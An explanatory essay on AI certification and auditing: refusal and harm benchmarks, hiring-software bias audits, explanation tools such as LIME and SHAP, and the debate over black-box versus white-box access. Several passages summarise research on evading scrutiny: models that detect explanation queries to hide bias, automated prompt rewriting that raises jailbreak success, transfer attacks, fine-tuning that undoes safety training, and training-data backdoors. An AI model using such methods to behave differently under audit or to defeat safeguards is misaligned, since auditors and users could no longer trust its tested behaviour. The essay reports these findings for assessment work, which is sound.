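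The two refusal limits complement each other, because without the second a chatbot could pass by refusing every delicate question. The questions it has to answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the chatbot must be able to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

The criteria for acceptability are partly political. The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A foreign buyer would be wrong to take a pass as evidence of "safety" in the usual sense.

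The pass marks make no allowance for chance, so ILAC would call this simple acceptance. If people check 1,000 answers, a model can give up to 100 bad ones and pass, and a model whose true rate of bad answers is 11 percent would still pass about one time in six. Under the 95 percent bound, the limit would be about 84 bad answers.

Because a single pass mark covers all 31 risks, a model can also fail completely on some of them and still pass. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Suppose it has 2,000 questions, and a model gives bad answers to all 150 questions on violence, terrorism and ethnic hatred, which are among those 17 risks, but to no others. Its rate of bad answers is 7.5 percent, so it will almost certainly pass.

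The provider can build the question banks and run the tests itself, though the standard is also meant as a reference for authorities and outside testers. Providers have to update the banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on a fixed set of answers. But the standard also recommends, as a safety measure, keeping a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. If those questions overlap with the ones in the assessment, the result is weak evidence of how the model will answer new ones.

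#### Everything else the standard checks

These tests are a small part of the assessment. Before collecting training data from a website or other source, a provider must check a sample and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 random items of each type of training data, and 96 percent must be acceptable. The assessment also covers consent for personal data, training for annotators, checks for hidden backdoors and a complaints channel. Much of this needs outside-the-box access.

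The assessor records "compliant" or "non-compliant" for each group of requirements. The standard doesn't create a seal that a provider could display on its website. The commercial value of a good result is that it helps with official filing.

The standard's effect on Chinese AI services is uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so it probably contains few requirements that large providers can't meet.

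### AILuminate: grades for chatbots

AILuminate measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives a harmful answer to someone who is looking for one. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with members from industry and universities, runs the official test with 12,000 private prompts per language and provides another 12,000 public ones for practice. The prompts cover 12 hazards, ranging from violent crime and self-harm to defamation and unqualified medical advice. Each test consists of one message and one answer, so it can't detect a chatbot that refuses at first but gives a harmful answer on the fifth attempt.

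A group of AI models grades the answers. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, MLCommons keeps the details of this group secret, because a provider could otherwise use the same graders as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The share of harmful answers then determines the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference system:

relative score = share of harmful answers / reference system's share of harmful answers

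| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% harmful answers |
| Very Good | Relative score of at most 0.5 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. "Good" therefore means about as safe as a good small model that anyone can download, whether or not that level of harm is tolerable.

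The standard for a "Good" also changes as the reference improves. Suppose a chatbot and the reference both give harmful answers 2 percent of the time, which earns the chatbot a "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 1 percent, the same chatbot drops to "Fair" without any change to its behaviour. This helps push the industry to improve, but it is awkward for a purchase contract, because neither side knows what next year's "Good" will require.

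#### Errors by the graders

MLCommons tuned its AI graders to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider this the largest known source of error and concede that the uncertainty can span several grades. They argue that the false flags have a limited effect on the grades, because the graders are equally strict with the reference system.

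This is only partly convincing, because false alarms by the graders move every system's score closer to the reference's. Suppose the reference really gives 1 percent harmful answers and a chatbot 2 percent, so the chatbot should get a "Fair". If the graders also flag 2 percent of the harmless answers, the measured shares are 2.98 and 3.96 percent. The relative score falls from 2 to 1.33, and the chatbot gets a "Good". A chatbot with 0.4 percent harmful answers would also get a "Good", although it should get a "Very Good".

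Grading errors matter even more for "Excellent", which has an absolute limit. If the graders flag 1 in 500 harmless answers, a chatbot that gives only harmless answers will have 0.2 percent of them flagged and miss the grade.

A chatbot that refuses every request would do very well on AILuminate because it gives no harmful answers. Unlike the Chinese scheme, AILuminate doesn't limit unnecessary refusals. MLCommons instead forbids providers from tuning a system to refuse the tested topics selectively, which is harder to check than a refusal rate.

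#### What providers may advertise

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives version 1.0 results for 15 systems from 2024. None was "Excellent", four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were each "Fair" on their own but "Good" with a filter that moderates their output. A grade for "Mistral Large" is therefore incomplete without a note of whether the filter was on.

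Under MLCommons' rules, a provider that advertises a benchmark result must keep the system's weights, standing instructions and safety features the same as in the test, and must state the version of the benchmark. Results from withdrawn versions must carry a prominent notice that they are obsolete. A provider that breaks the rules risks a public correction or a permanent ban. MLCommons relies partly on periodic declarations by providers to enforce the rules.

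Even a correctly advertised grade describes only how a product responds to fairly unskilled users. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval had software rewrite harmful prompts until they worked. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. MLCommons is now developing a separate benchmark for such attacks. It also publishes a list of ways AILuminate could fail, along with remedies it hasn't adopted, such as searching the web for leaked prompts or collecting prompts from chatbots in real use.

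MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 109 benchmarked models across the AILuminate tests. That shows that developers are interested, but not that their chatbots do less harm. Companies that sponsored the first version could have their systems included in the results, and employees of Google and Meta helped write the benchmark used to grade their employers' models. Such involvement is normal for an industry standard, but it means the benchmark isn't strictly a third-party assessment.

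### New York City: bias audits without a pass mark

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

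impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30 and 24 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. For software that gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

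The auditor normally takes these figures from past applications and doesn't choose the inputs. Test data are allowed only if there are too few past cases for a "statistically significant" audit, an undefined phrase that Cen and Alur criticise. Small groups make the measured ratios imprecise. With only 100 women among the applicants, a measured ratio of 0.8 would be compatible with true ratios from below 0.6 to above 1. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

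Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the ratio. US employers and courts often use four fifths, or 0.8, as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, but an employer whose software scores 0.3 can publish that figure and still comply with the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit measures the software, but compliance under this law depends only on whether the employer commissioned the audit, published the results and notified the candidates.

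The same audit would become a pass-or-fail test if the law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group and specified how to deal with small groups. Even then, a pass would not show whether the software picks suitable people, because a program that chose applicants at random would also have impact ratios close to 1.

#### Few employers publish an audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one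 that the law doesn't cover.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may be that even-handed, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers with bad results may publish nothing, because they can decide that the law doesn't apply to their software or stop using it. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

Official enforcement has also been weak. The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies (New York State Comptroller's office, 2025, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*).

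### How close each scheme comes to certification

| | FIDO | GB/T 45654-2025 | AILuminate | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Sensor and matching software | Generative AI services, including their training data | Single answers from chatbots | Selection rates of hiring software |
| Who holds the test | Accredited laboratory, with newly recruited people | Provider, authority or outside tester | MLCommons, with private prompts | Independent auditor, mostly with past applications |
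| Pass mark | Absolute limits for each level | 90% acceptable answers, 95% correct refusals, 5% unnecessary refusals | None, and most grades are relative | None |
| Allowance for chance | 80% upper bound | Minimum sample only | None in the grade | None |
| What the provider may say | This version is certified at this level | The service met the standard's requirements | This version received this grade | An auditor examined the software, with these results |
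| Known effect | Error rates in daily use are hard to observe | Enforcement of stricter parts is doubtful | Many models graded, effect on harm unknown | 18 of 391 employers had posted audits |

FIDO's scheme is full certification, with a written requirement, an accredited laboratory, a rule for deciding when results are uncertain, and a certificate that names the product. The Chinese standard also has requirements and pass marks, but a provider that tests itself and reports the result to an authority is making a declaration rather than being certified. AILuminate and audits under Local Law 144 produce results, and others decide whether those results are good enough. A buyer could turn either into a requirement by writing "at least Very Good" or "no impact ratio below 0.8" into a contract.

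FIDO also has the easiest task of the four, because whether a finger belongs to the phone's owner is a matter of fact. People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or a ratio of 0.8 is fair. The retailer's e-mail router is closer to a fingerprint sensor than to a chatbot in this respect, although clerks may still disagree about where an e-mail belongs.

Unlike an e-mail sorter, these products all do critical work. They control access to accounts, discuss suicide with users or influence who gets a job, and the organisations behind the schemes don't treat a good test result as sufficient. FIDO requires makers of the selfie software it certifies to document how they stop attackers from bypassing the camera and feeding a fake video directly into the program. The Chinese standard requires additional protection for services that give medical information or psychological counselling.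 AILuminate is only a benchmark, and its owner, MLCommons, advises people not to rely on it alone when they assess a system's safety (*What is the AILuminate benchmark?*).

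## What explanation tools would add

FIDO's laboratories count how often a sensor lets in the wrong person, and MLCommons counts harmful answers. Neither count depends on why the product made a mistake. Explanation tools, which researchers call explainable AI (XAI), are meant to supply the reason. For the retailer's router, the reason could matter even when the answers are right, because the router might identify danger reports by a cue that will be missing from next month's reports.

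### One misrouted message, several explanations

Suppose a customer writes "Charger burnt, refund please", and the router sends the message to returns. It gives every message a score for product safety and sends it there if the score is at least 50 percent. A tester tries the message with and without two of its words:

| Words left in | Score for product safety |
|---|---|
| Neither "burnt" nor "refund" | 10% |
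| Only "refund" | 10% |
| Only "burnt" | 90% |
| Both | 40% |

Feature attribution rates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest method removes one word at a time. For example, if removing "burnt" lowers the score from 40 to 10, "burnt" contributed +30 points. If removing "refund" raises it from 40 to 90, "refund" contributed −50.

SHAP, a popular tool, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It adds the words in every possible order and averages the change each word makes. "Burnt" adds 80 points if it comes before "refund" and 30 if it comes after, an average of +55. "Refund" changes nothing if it comes first and takes away 50 points if it comes second, an average of −25. Together they make up the 30 points between the lowest row of the table and the highest. For n words, the contribution of word i is

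φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of the other words

where v(S) is the score when only the words in S remain. A message of 20 words has more than a million such sets, so in practice the software tries a sample of them.

LIME, another popular tool, removes random words from the message many times and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the best fit to the four scores above gives "burnt" +47 and "refund" −33.

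A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Here, the message would have gone to product safety if it hadn't contained the word "refund". *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German white paper by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues, uses a loan as its example. A counterfactual tells the applicant how much more income would have been enough, not just that income had the strongest negative influence. But the paper adds that good counterfactuals are hard to generate and that their advice is often unclear or unrealistic, as it would be if a customer with a burnt charger were told she should have left out the word "refund".

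All of these tools explain a single decision. Concept-based explanations can also describe a whole model in terms of ideas that people recognise. The white paper's example is a model that identifies vehicles and relies on the concept "tyres". For the router, the concept might be "danger", which a customer could express as "burnt", "smoke" or "too hot to touch". Such concepts are often hard to find, and most concept-based methods take a lot of effort and work with only one type of model.

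#### Explanations without internal access

The tester filled in the table by sending the router four messages. LIME, the common version of SHAP and many counterfactual methods also need only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, so an assessor with black-box access can use them. Whether to use explanations is therefore a separate decision from whether to require access to the weights, although the phrase "black box" tends to obscure the difference.

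The assessor needs permission to send many queries, and it helps to have the router's scores. If the router returned only a department name, the tester would see that one of the four versions reaches product safety, and SHAP would give the two words equal and opposite weights. Methods that trace a model's internal calculations, including many concept-based ones, need white-box access.

### What 15 experts expected

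Fresz and colleagues, from Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes, interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024. They chose people who knew about AI, explanation methods or certification, and asked what the methods could contribute to safe development and certification. The expected impact varied by interviewee:

| Expected impact | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
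| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

Nobody expected a high impact. This was a set of long conversations with selected people, so the numbers don't represent the profession.

The experts split roughly into two groups. Some saw little use for explanations, because performance thresholds already exist and a product either meets them or doesn't. Others valued explanations for finding errors early. I think both can be right, because they have different jobs in mind. A developer who discovers that the router relies on a strange cue can quickly repair the training data. The certifier comes later and has to judge the finished product.

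*AI Certification*, a later summary by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, reports that in the experts' experience, explanations worked best for communication between specialists. They worked badly when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex. The experts also found it difficult, perhaps impossible, to judge objectively whether an explanation was good. They put more hope in formal verification, which gives guarantees for particular properties of a model, and in models that are transparent by design.

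The study's later version, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, draws the same conclusion from the same 15 interviews. It summarises the results as recommendations for policy makers and for researchers and developers of explanation methods. In both versions, Fresz and colleagues expect explanations to have a limited impact on certification, which needs comprehensive and correct information about a product, because explanations can reveal only some of a model's faults.

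In their white paper, Fresz and colleagues make a stronger argument against black-box tests. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers set a maximum failure probability for random faults. They argue that errors in a model whose reasoning nobody understands would have to count as random, and that nobody could show that the probability of these errors is below the maximum. This is too pessimistic for an e-mail router, because testing a random sample can put an upper bound on its error rate even if nobody understands its reasoning. The argument is much stronger for brakes, whose permitted failure rate is too low for such a test to verify.

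### Why explanations are weak evidence for a certificate

#### They disagree

The three attribution methods gave these results for the same message:

| Method | "burnt" | "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word | +30 | −50 |
| LIME | +47 | −33 |
| SHAP | +55 | −25 |

An auditor who removes one word at a time will report that "refund" mattered most, but the same auditor using LIME or SHAP will report that "burnt" did. All three calculations are correct and use the same scores. They disagree because they define "contribution" differently, and the requirement for a router doesn't specify which definition is right.

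Explanation methods can also disagree about images. The Fraunhofer white paper shows six methods applied to one model's classification of one butterfly photograph, and they highlight partly different areas.

Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines explanations of models' internal circuits, found that the conclusions depend on choices that a competent analyst could defend either way. It reasonably assumes that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Counting misrouted e-mails comes much closer to meeting that standard, provided the auditors agree on the sample and the reference answers.

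#### They can be unstable

LIME and sampling versions of SHAP try a random selection of changes to a message, so two runs on the same message can give different weights. Using more samples reduces this variation. A trivial change to the message may also change the explanation.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured the stability of explanations for text models in 64,800 cases. When the input changed slightly, the explanations for small, older types of model changed in nearly half of all cases. Explanations for larger language models changed about 73 percent less often on average, and those for the largest models were the most stable. The problem may therefore shrink as providers adopt larger models, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. According to the Fraunhofer white paper, neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees an explanation that matches what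 the model does.

#### A provider can manipulate them

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a provider could hide a model's bias from both explanation tools. The tools query a model with artificial variations of real cases. These often look unlike anything a real user would send, so software can learn to recognise them. It then applies the biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to the variations, so the explanation shows the harmless rule. Volkswagen's cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them.

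Test e-mails can come from normal traffic, but an explanation tool such as LIME works by changing real inputs. An auditor who distrusts the provider should therefore trust a LIME explanation less than an error rate measured in normal service.

Developers can also weaken explanations by accident. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, trained models that detect hate speech to depend less on words such as "black" or "Muslim". This often made the models fairer, but explanations based on attention, an internal measure of which words a model uses, became much worse at revealing the remaining bias. Explanations based on removing words and observing how the model's output changed still worked.

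#### They have no pass mark

Even if the explanations are correct and stable, someone has to read all 1,000 from the router's test and decide which are suspicious. No rule determines whether the router fails if eleven look odd, and even if none do, it may still have a fault that the tool didn't show or the reader didn't recognise. The requirement could limit the number of odd explanations, but people would first have to agree on what makes an explanation odd, and they would probably disagree about that more than they do about where an e-mail belongs.

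### Right answers for the wrong reason

The best argument for explanation tools comes from models that scored well by using accidental cues.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.) An explanation method highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the car as a horse.

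A better benchmark would have exposed the classifier's reliance on the tag. The tag appeared in both the training and the test pictures because both came from the same collection. Horse pictures from anywhere else would have had no tag, and the classifier would have missed many of them. A test set that covered the intended use would have revealed this failure even if nobody knew about the tag. But if a customer only sorted pictures from that collection, the tag would be a good clue and the high score would be accurate.

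*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave et al., 2021) examined models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so a model could score well by recognising the source. Explanations highlighted text markers on the X-rays and differences in how patients were positioned, which have nothing to do with the lungs.

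In this case a better benchmark did expose the fault, because the models performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The explanations then helped show why. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals is not always enough, because some shortcuts work there too. They conclude that explanations should be required before such models are used on patients.

Suppose that in every hospital the sickest patients lie down for their X-ray and the others stand. A model meant to detect infection will score well everywhere if it recognises the patient's position, and its measured error rate will be correct. Doctors would learn nothing from it, since they can see who is lying down, and it would fail in a hospital that started X-raying everyone in bed. A benchmark can detect this by comparing infected and uninfected patients in the same position. But someone first has to suspect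 that the model uses position, and an explanation of its output is one way to find that out.

The same could happen to the retailer. Suppose staff add "[SAFETY]" to the subject line of every danger report after dealing with it, and the provider trains the router on these archived messages. If the tester draws from the same archive, the router finds nearly every report by its tag. A test on messages as they first arrive would expose the fault, but only after employees had labelled a new sample. An explanation of a single correctly routed message might reveal it in a minute.

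It makes sense to explain some of the right answers as well as the errors. If an accidental cue is behind 5 percent of the router's correct answers, a random sample of 59 correct answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case. Somebody still has to notice the cue, and although "[SAFETY]" is obvious, few people would be suspicious of a weight on the word "Tuesday".

### Whether explanations help auditors find faults

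The French data protection authority, the CNIL, asked some of its staff to try two explanation tools in an invented scenario. The lawyer Van Quathem describes the trial. IBEX is meant to explain an AI system, and Algocate checks whether a decision can be justified against specific standards. Both use only inputs and outputs and deal with one decision at a time.

The CNIL asked its staff whether they could follow the explanations, whether the explanations helped them understand the system, and whether the tools would make an auditor's work easier. The staff had difficulties with both tools, especially because they were complex and hard to use in real conditions. Some would understandably have preferred a general account of how the system works, since an authority usually investigates a system and not one person's result. The trial collected opinions, so it can't show whether auditors find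 more faults with the tools than without them.

The CNIL hasn't rejected explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Its *AI systems compliance* page, which collects guides and resources, lists both among its development tools.

#### Finding biased decisions and judging a whole model

Wang and colleagues measured how well explanations reveal a fault. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion and had models decide whether each was hate speech. To measure bias directly, they replaced the group, for example "black" with "white", and recorded how much the model's confidence changed. They then checked whether 16 variants of explanation methods gave the group's name more weight in the comments where confidence changed more.

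The best explanation methods were good at identifying biased decisions. In one test, researchers flagged the half of 4,000 decisions in which the explanation gave the most weight to the name of a race. Replacing the race changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 points in the other half. GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model asked to spot the biased decisions instead, flagged 399. The average change was 4.42 points in those decisions and 2.35 points in the rest. A small human study also suggests that such explanations can help people check for bias.

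For choosing the fairest of several models, however, no explanation method consistently did as well as replacing the words in a few hundred other comments and measuring the effect. For the language models, this direct measurement ranked the candidates perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against using explanations to choose between models.

A certifier's decision is closer to this second task, since it concerns the whole product. Replacing words also needs only query access, takes fewer resources than most explanations and produces a number on which a certifier can set a limit. But the tester must know which words to replace. This study doesn't show that explanations would do better on this point, because its method also relied on a prepared list of words, whose weights it looked up.

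#### An AI model as the auditor

An auditor can also have a language model investigate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes. They then made 24 copies and planted one fault in each. Some copies underestimated the risk of a subgroup, so that a 50 percent risk appeared as 27 percent. Others reversed the effect of a risk factor or contained a sudden jump, for example at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only send invented patients and read the predictions.

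The AI found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures concerned the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Liu and Yang tried giving the AI access to the weights for two networks, and its descriptions were about equally accurate with and without them.

But of the 1,089 problems it reported that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of those failures described something present in the model but small, and 15 percent of the 1,089 didn't correspond to anything the program could find. Even for the models without a planted fault, 21 of 24 audits listed at least one problem. A certifier who failed products because of such reports would reject almost all of them.

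An ordinary script found all 24 faults. Its programmers knew which three kinds to look for, which was a great advantage, but the AI's instructions also named them. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody names the kind of fault in advance. An auditor would most want help in that situation, because a test for a known kind of fault can simply be added to the benchmark.

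One suggestion is to have the AI propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads it. An auditor could then turn a confirmed problem into a limit. For example, if the AI reports that the router sends danger reports to the wrong place when they also mention money, the tester can collect 500 such messages and count how many are misrouted. The new limit should apply only from the next test, on new messages.

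Tools that look inside a model have produced mixed results too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), they helped auditors find a planted racial bias, but one of them made a bias about age harder to find.

### When an auditor can leave explanations out

In teaching slides on auditing algorithms, Le Merrer (2024) distinguishes two kinds of audit. In a "Bobby" audit, the auditor looks for a clearly defined breach, while in a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor builds a simplified model of the system and reasons from that. LIME is a tool for Sherlock audits. A benchmark test with a pass mark is a Bobby audit, which is enough for the retailer's router.

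If the tester samples messages as the router receives them and repeats the test when the messages change, any accidental cue the router relies on either causes errors, which the test counts, or does no harm for now. Staff forward misrouted messages, and customers have no right to know why a message went to billing first. An explanation could not change the verdict, since a router that misroutes 60 of 1,000 messages fails whatever the reasons for its errors.

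Leaving explanations out is much harder to defend if the test cases come from the same archive as the training data, or if the product will be used in conditions that the test can't sample. For example, a certifier can't test the X-ray model on next year's patients at a hospital that hasn't bought it yet. Knowing that the model relies on the lungs is some reason to expect a similar score there, though it is weaker evidence than a test in that hospital.

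A reasonable compromise is to use explanation tools before the test but not to reach the verdict. The auditor spends a day explaining a few dozen answers, adds whatever looks suspicious to the benchmark as a separate group, and then bases the verdict on the error counts. The provider could do the same before it submits the product. Explanations can also be useful in disputes. According to the Fraunhofer white paper, experts used them in a court case about whether the hotel search site Trivago had misrepresented how its algorithm worked.

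### When people have a right to reasons

Suppose CV screening software passes every test and wrongly rejects only 1 in 1,000 suitable applicants. A rejected applicant can't learn from this error rate why the software rejected them, whether or not the rejection was correct, because the rate only describes the software's decisions on average.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. It applies when an organisation uses a system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text amended in 2026, as quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The organisation that uses the system, here the employer, must provide these explanations. An employer that buys software with no way of explaining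 its rankings will therefore have a legal problem, even if the software has a good certificate.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people rights when a decision is fully automated. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) describes a long dispute over whether these include a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice settled much of it, in the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court added that it might be enough to say how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

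These laws do not require LIME or SHAP. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that in law, transparency is a means to other ends, such as challenging a decision, while XAI researchers tend to treat it as an end in itself. They also note that some legal scholars worry bad automated decisions will become acceptable as long as everyone gets some explanation, even one that doesn't help them contest the outcome.

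A false explanation may be worse than none. If a tool attributes a rejection to a gap in the CV when the software based it on a postcode, the applicant will contest the wrong thing. Dandl, Ewald and Valer (2025) show that methods for rating the importance of each input can mislead people who overlook technical details, using the example of software that invites applicants to interviews. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) gives the best marks to methods that are robust and faithful to the model, and suggests using counterfactuals to present their results more simply.

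Software that doesn't need a separate explanation tool is safer to buy. If a screener adds up points for qualifications and experience, the employer can see the reasons in the calculation. Gyevnar and colleagues note that such explanations are true to the decision by design, whereas those that a tool infers afterwards may distort it, though transparent models are usually less accurate. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) urges "extreme caution" with AI that can't give its true reasons where the law or public safety demands them, because people then have to rely partly on its statistical behaviour. I agree for the CV screener, but the retailer is buying the e-mail router for its statistical behaviour.

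Where people have a right to reasons, the requirement can include those reasons, and a certifier can test some of them without looking inside the product. If a rejection comes with the explanation that two more years of experience would have led to an interview, the certifier can add two years to the CV and run it again. After repeating this for 1,000 random rejections, the certifier can count the false explanations and apply the same upper bound as for misrouted e-mails.

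## What a fuller assessment finds that a black-box test misses

Much of what the EU AI Act requires of CV-screening software does not appear in its outputs. A certifier can check those outputs, including the software's rankings and the reasons it gives for them, without looking inside it. But test CVs cannot show whether the provider had permission to use its training data, or whether anyone would notice if the software got worse later.

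### What outputs can show about the AI Act's requirements

Buscemi and colleagues turn the Act into 66 methods of checking a system. They divide these into controls, which cover documents, procedures and safeguards, and tests of how the system behaves. Only about a fifth of the methods are tests, and none of the tests cover human oversight or record-keeping. Some tests also need more than outputs, such as a search of the training data for groups with too few examples. The proportion of tests is only a rough guide because it depends on how finely they split each duty.

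A tester who can only send CVs to a screener and read the rankings would get this far with the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems:

| Requirement | Can outputs show it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Not at all | The provider has to keep identifying and reducing risks throughout the product's life. A test may expose a risk that the provider missed, but a good result doesn't show that anyone looked for risks. |
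| Data governance (Article 10) | Not at all | Poor results for older applicants hint that the training data contained too few of them, but only the data can confirm it. Good results say nothing about where the data came from. |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Not at all | Someone has to read the documents. |
| Logging (Article 12) | Not at all | Logs are separate from rankings. With permission to read them, a tester could send 100 CVs and look for 100 entries. |
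| Transparency (Article 13) | Partly | A tester can compare the error rates in the instructions with measured ones, but has to ask recruiters whether they understand the instructions. |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Partly | A tester can check that a recruiter's correction takes effect, but not whether busy recruiters ever correct anything. |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Fully | A random sample can show that the error rate is below a limit, provided the limit is high enough to measure and people agree on who is suitable. |
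| Robustness (Article 15) | Partly | A tester can add typing errors or odd layouts and count the wrong rankings, but can't try every disturbance or see whether a backup takes over when a server fails. |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Partly | A successful attack through a CV proves a weakness. Failed attacks prove little, and a thief who copies the model doesn't change its rankings. |

Accuracy is the only requirement that a tester can fully demonstrate from outputs, and the result holds only until the software or the applicants change. But a tester can also use outputs to disprove claims that outputs alone can't prove. If the documentation gives an error rate of 2 percent for applicants over 50, and a tester measures 9 percent on a large sample, the documentation is wrong.

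A black-box test can check only part of human oversight. An employer could give its recruiters 50 rankings with five deliberate mistakes and count how many they correct. That would be a good test of the recruiters and the software together, but not of the software alone. Buscemi and colleagues apply their framework to software that detects cyberattacks on cars and asks a person to check when it is unsure. A tester could trigger such a request, but would need the manufacturer's records to find out who has the authority to approve changes to the software.

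### The dispute over access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access for serious scrutiny. A black-box tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, and some failures are almost impossible to find this way.

A backdoor is the clearest example. Suppose somebody tampers with an e-mail router's training data so that it sends any message containing a certain string of eight letters to billing. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings, so a tester who tries a million of them has roughly a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output most strongly towards an error, and use them to guide the search. This is much better than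 guessing, though it doesn't guarantee that the auditor will find the backdoor.

Black-box testers can get some of the benefit of access to a model's internals by calculating an attack on an openly available model and then trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. The method works only if the two models share the weakness.

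White-box access also allows fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a large language model's safety training. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request in a test may therefore still have the knowledge to answer such requests. An auditor can check for this by fine-tuning the model, which matters if customers can fine-tune it too or if somebody might steal the weights.

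An auditor without access to a chatbot's parts also can't tell whether it is safe because of the model or because a separate filter catches the model's bad answers. The difference matters to a customer who switches the filter off. Some faults are in the training data rather than in any particular answer. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked.

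Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators false confidence and helps careless developers look responsible.

#### The case for starting with outputs

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the finished model. They prefer the finished model because the other three don't determine how a product behaves. Developers can train very different models on the same data, so an auditor who finds a flaw in the data can't be sure that it affects the product. But if an auditor sends the product a CV and gets an absurd ranking, the auditor knows which system produced it.

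Cen and Alur use Facebook to illustrate the value and limits of looking at training. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind its news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts which attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider. But an auditor who knew only about this weighting couldn't have calculated how much misinformation users would see.

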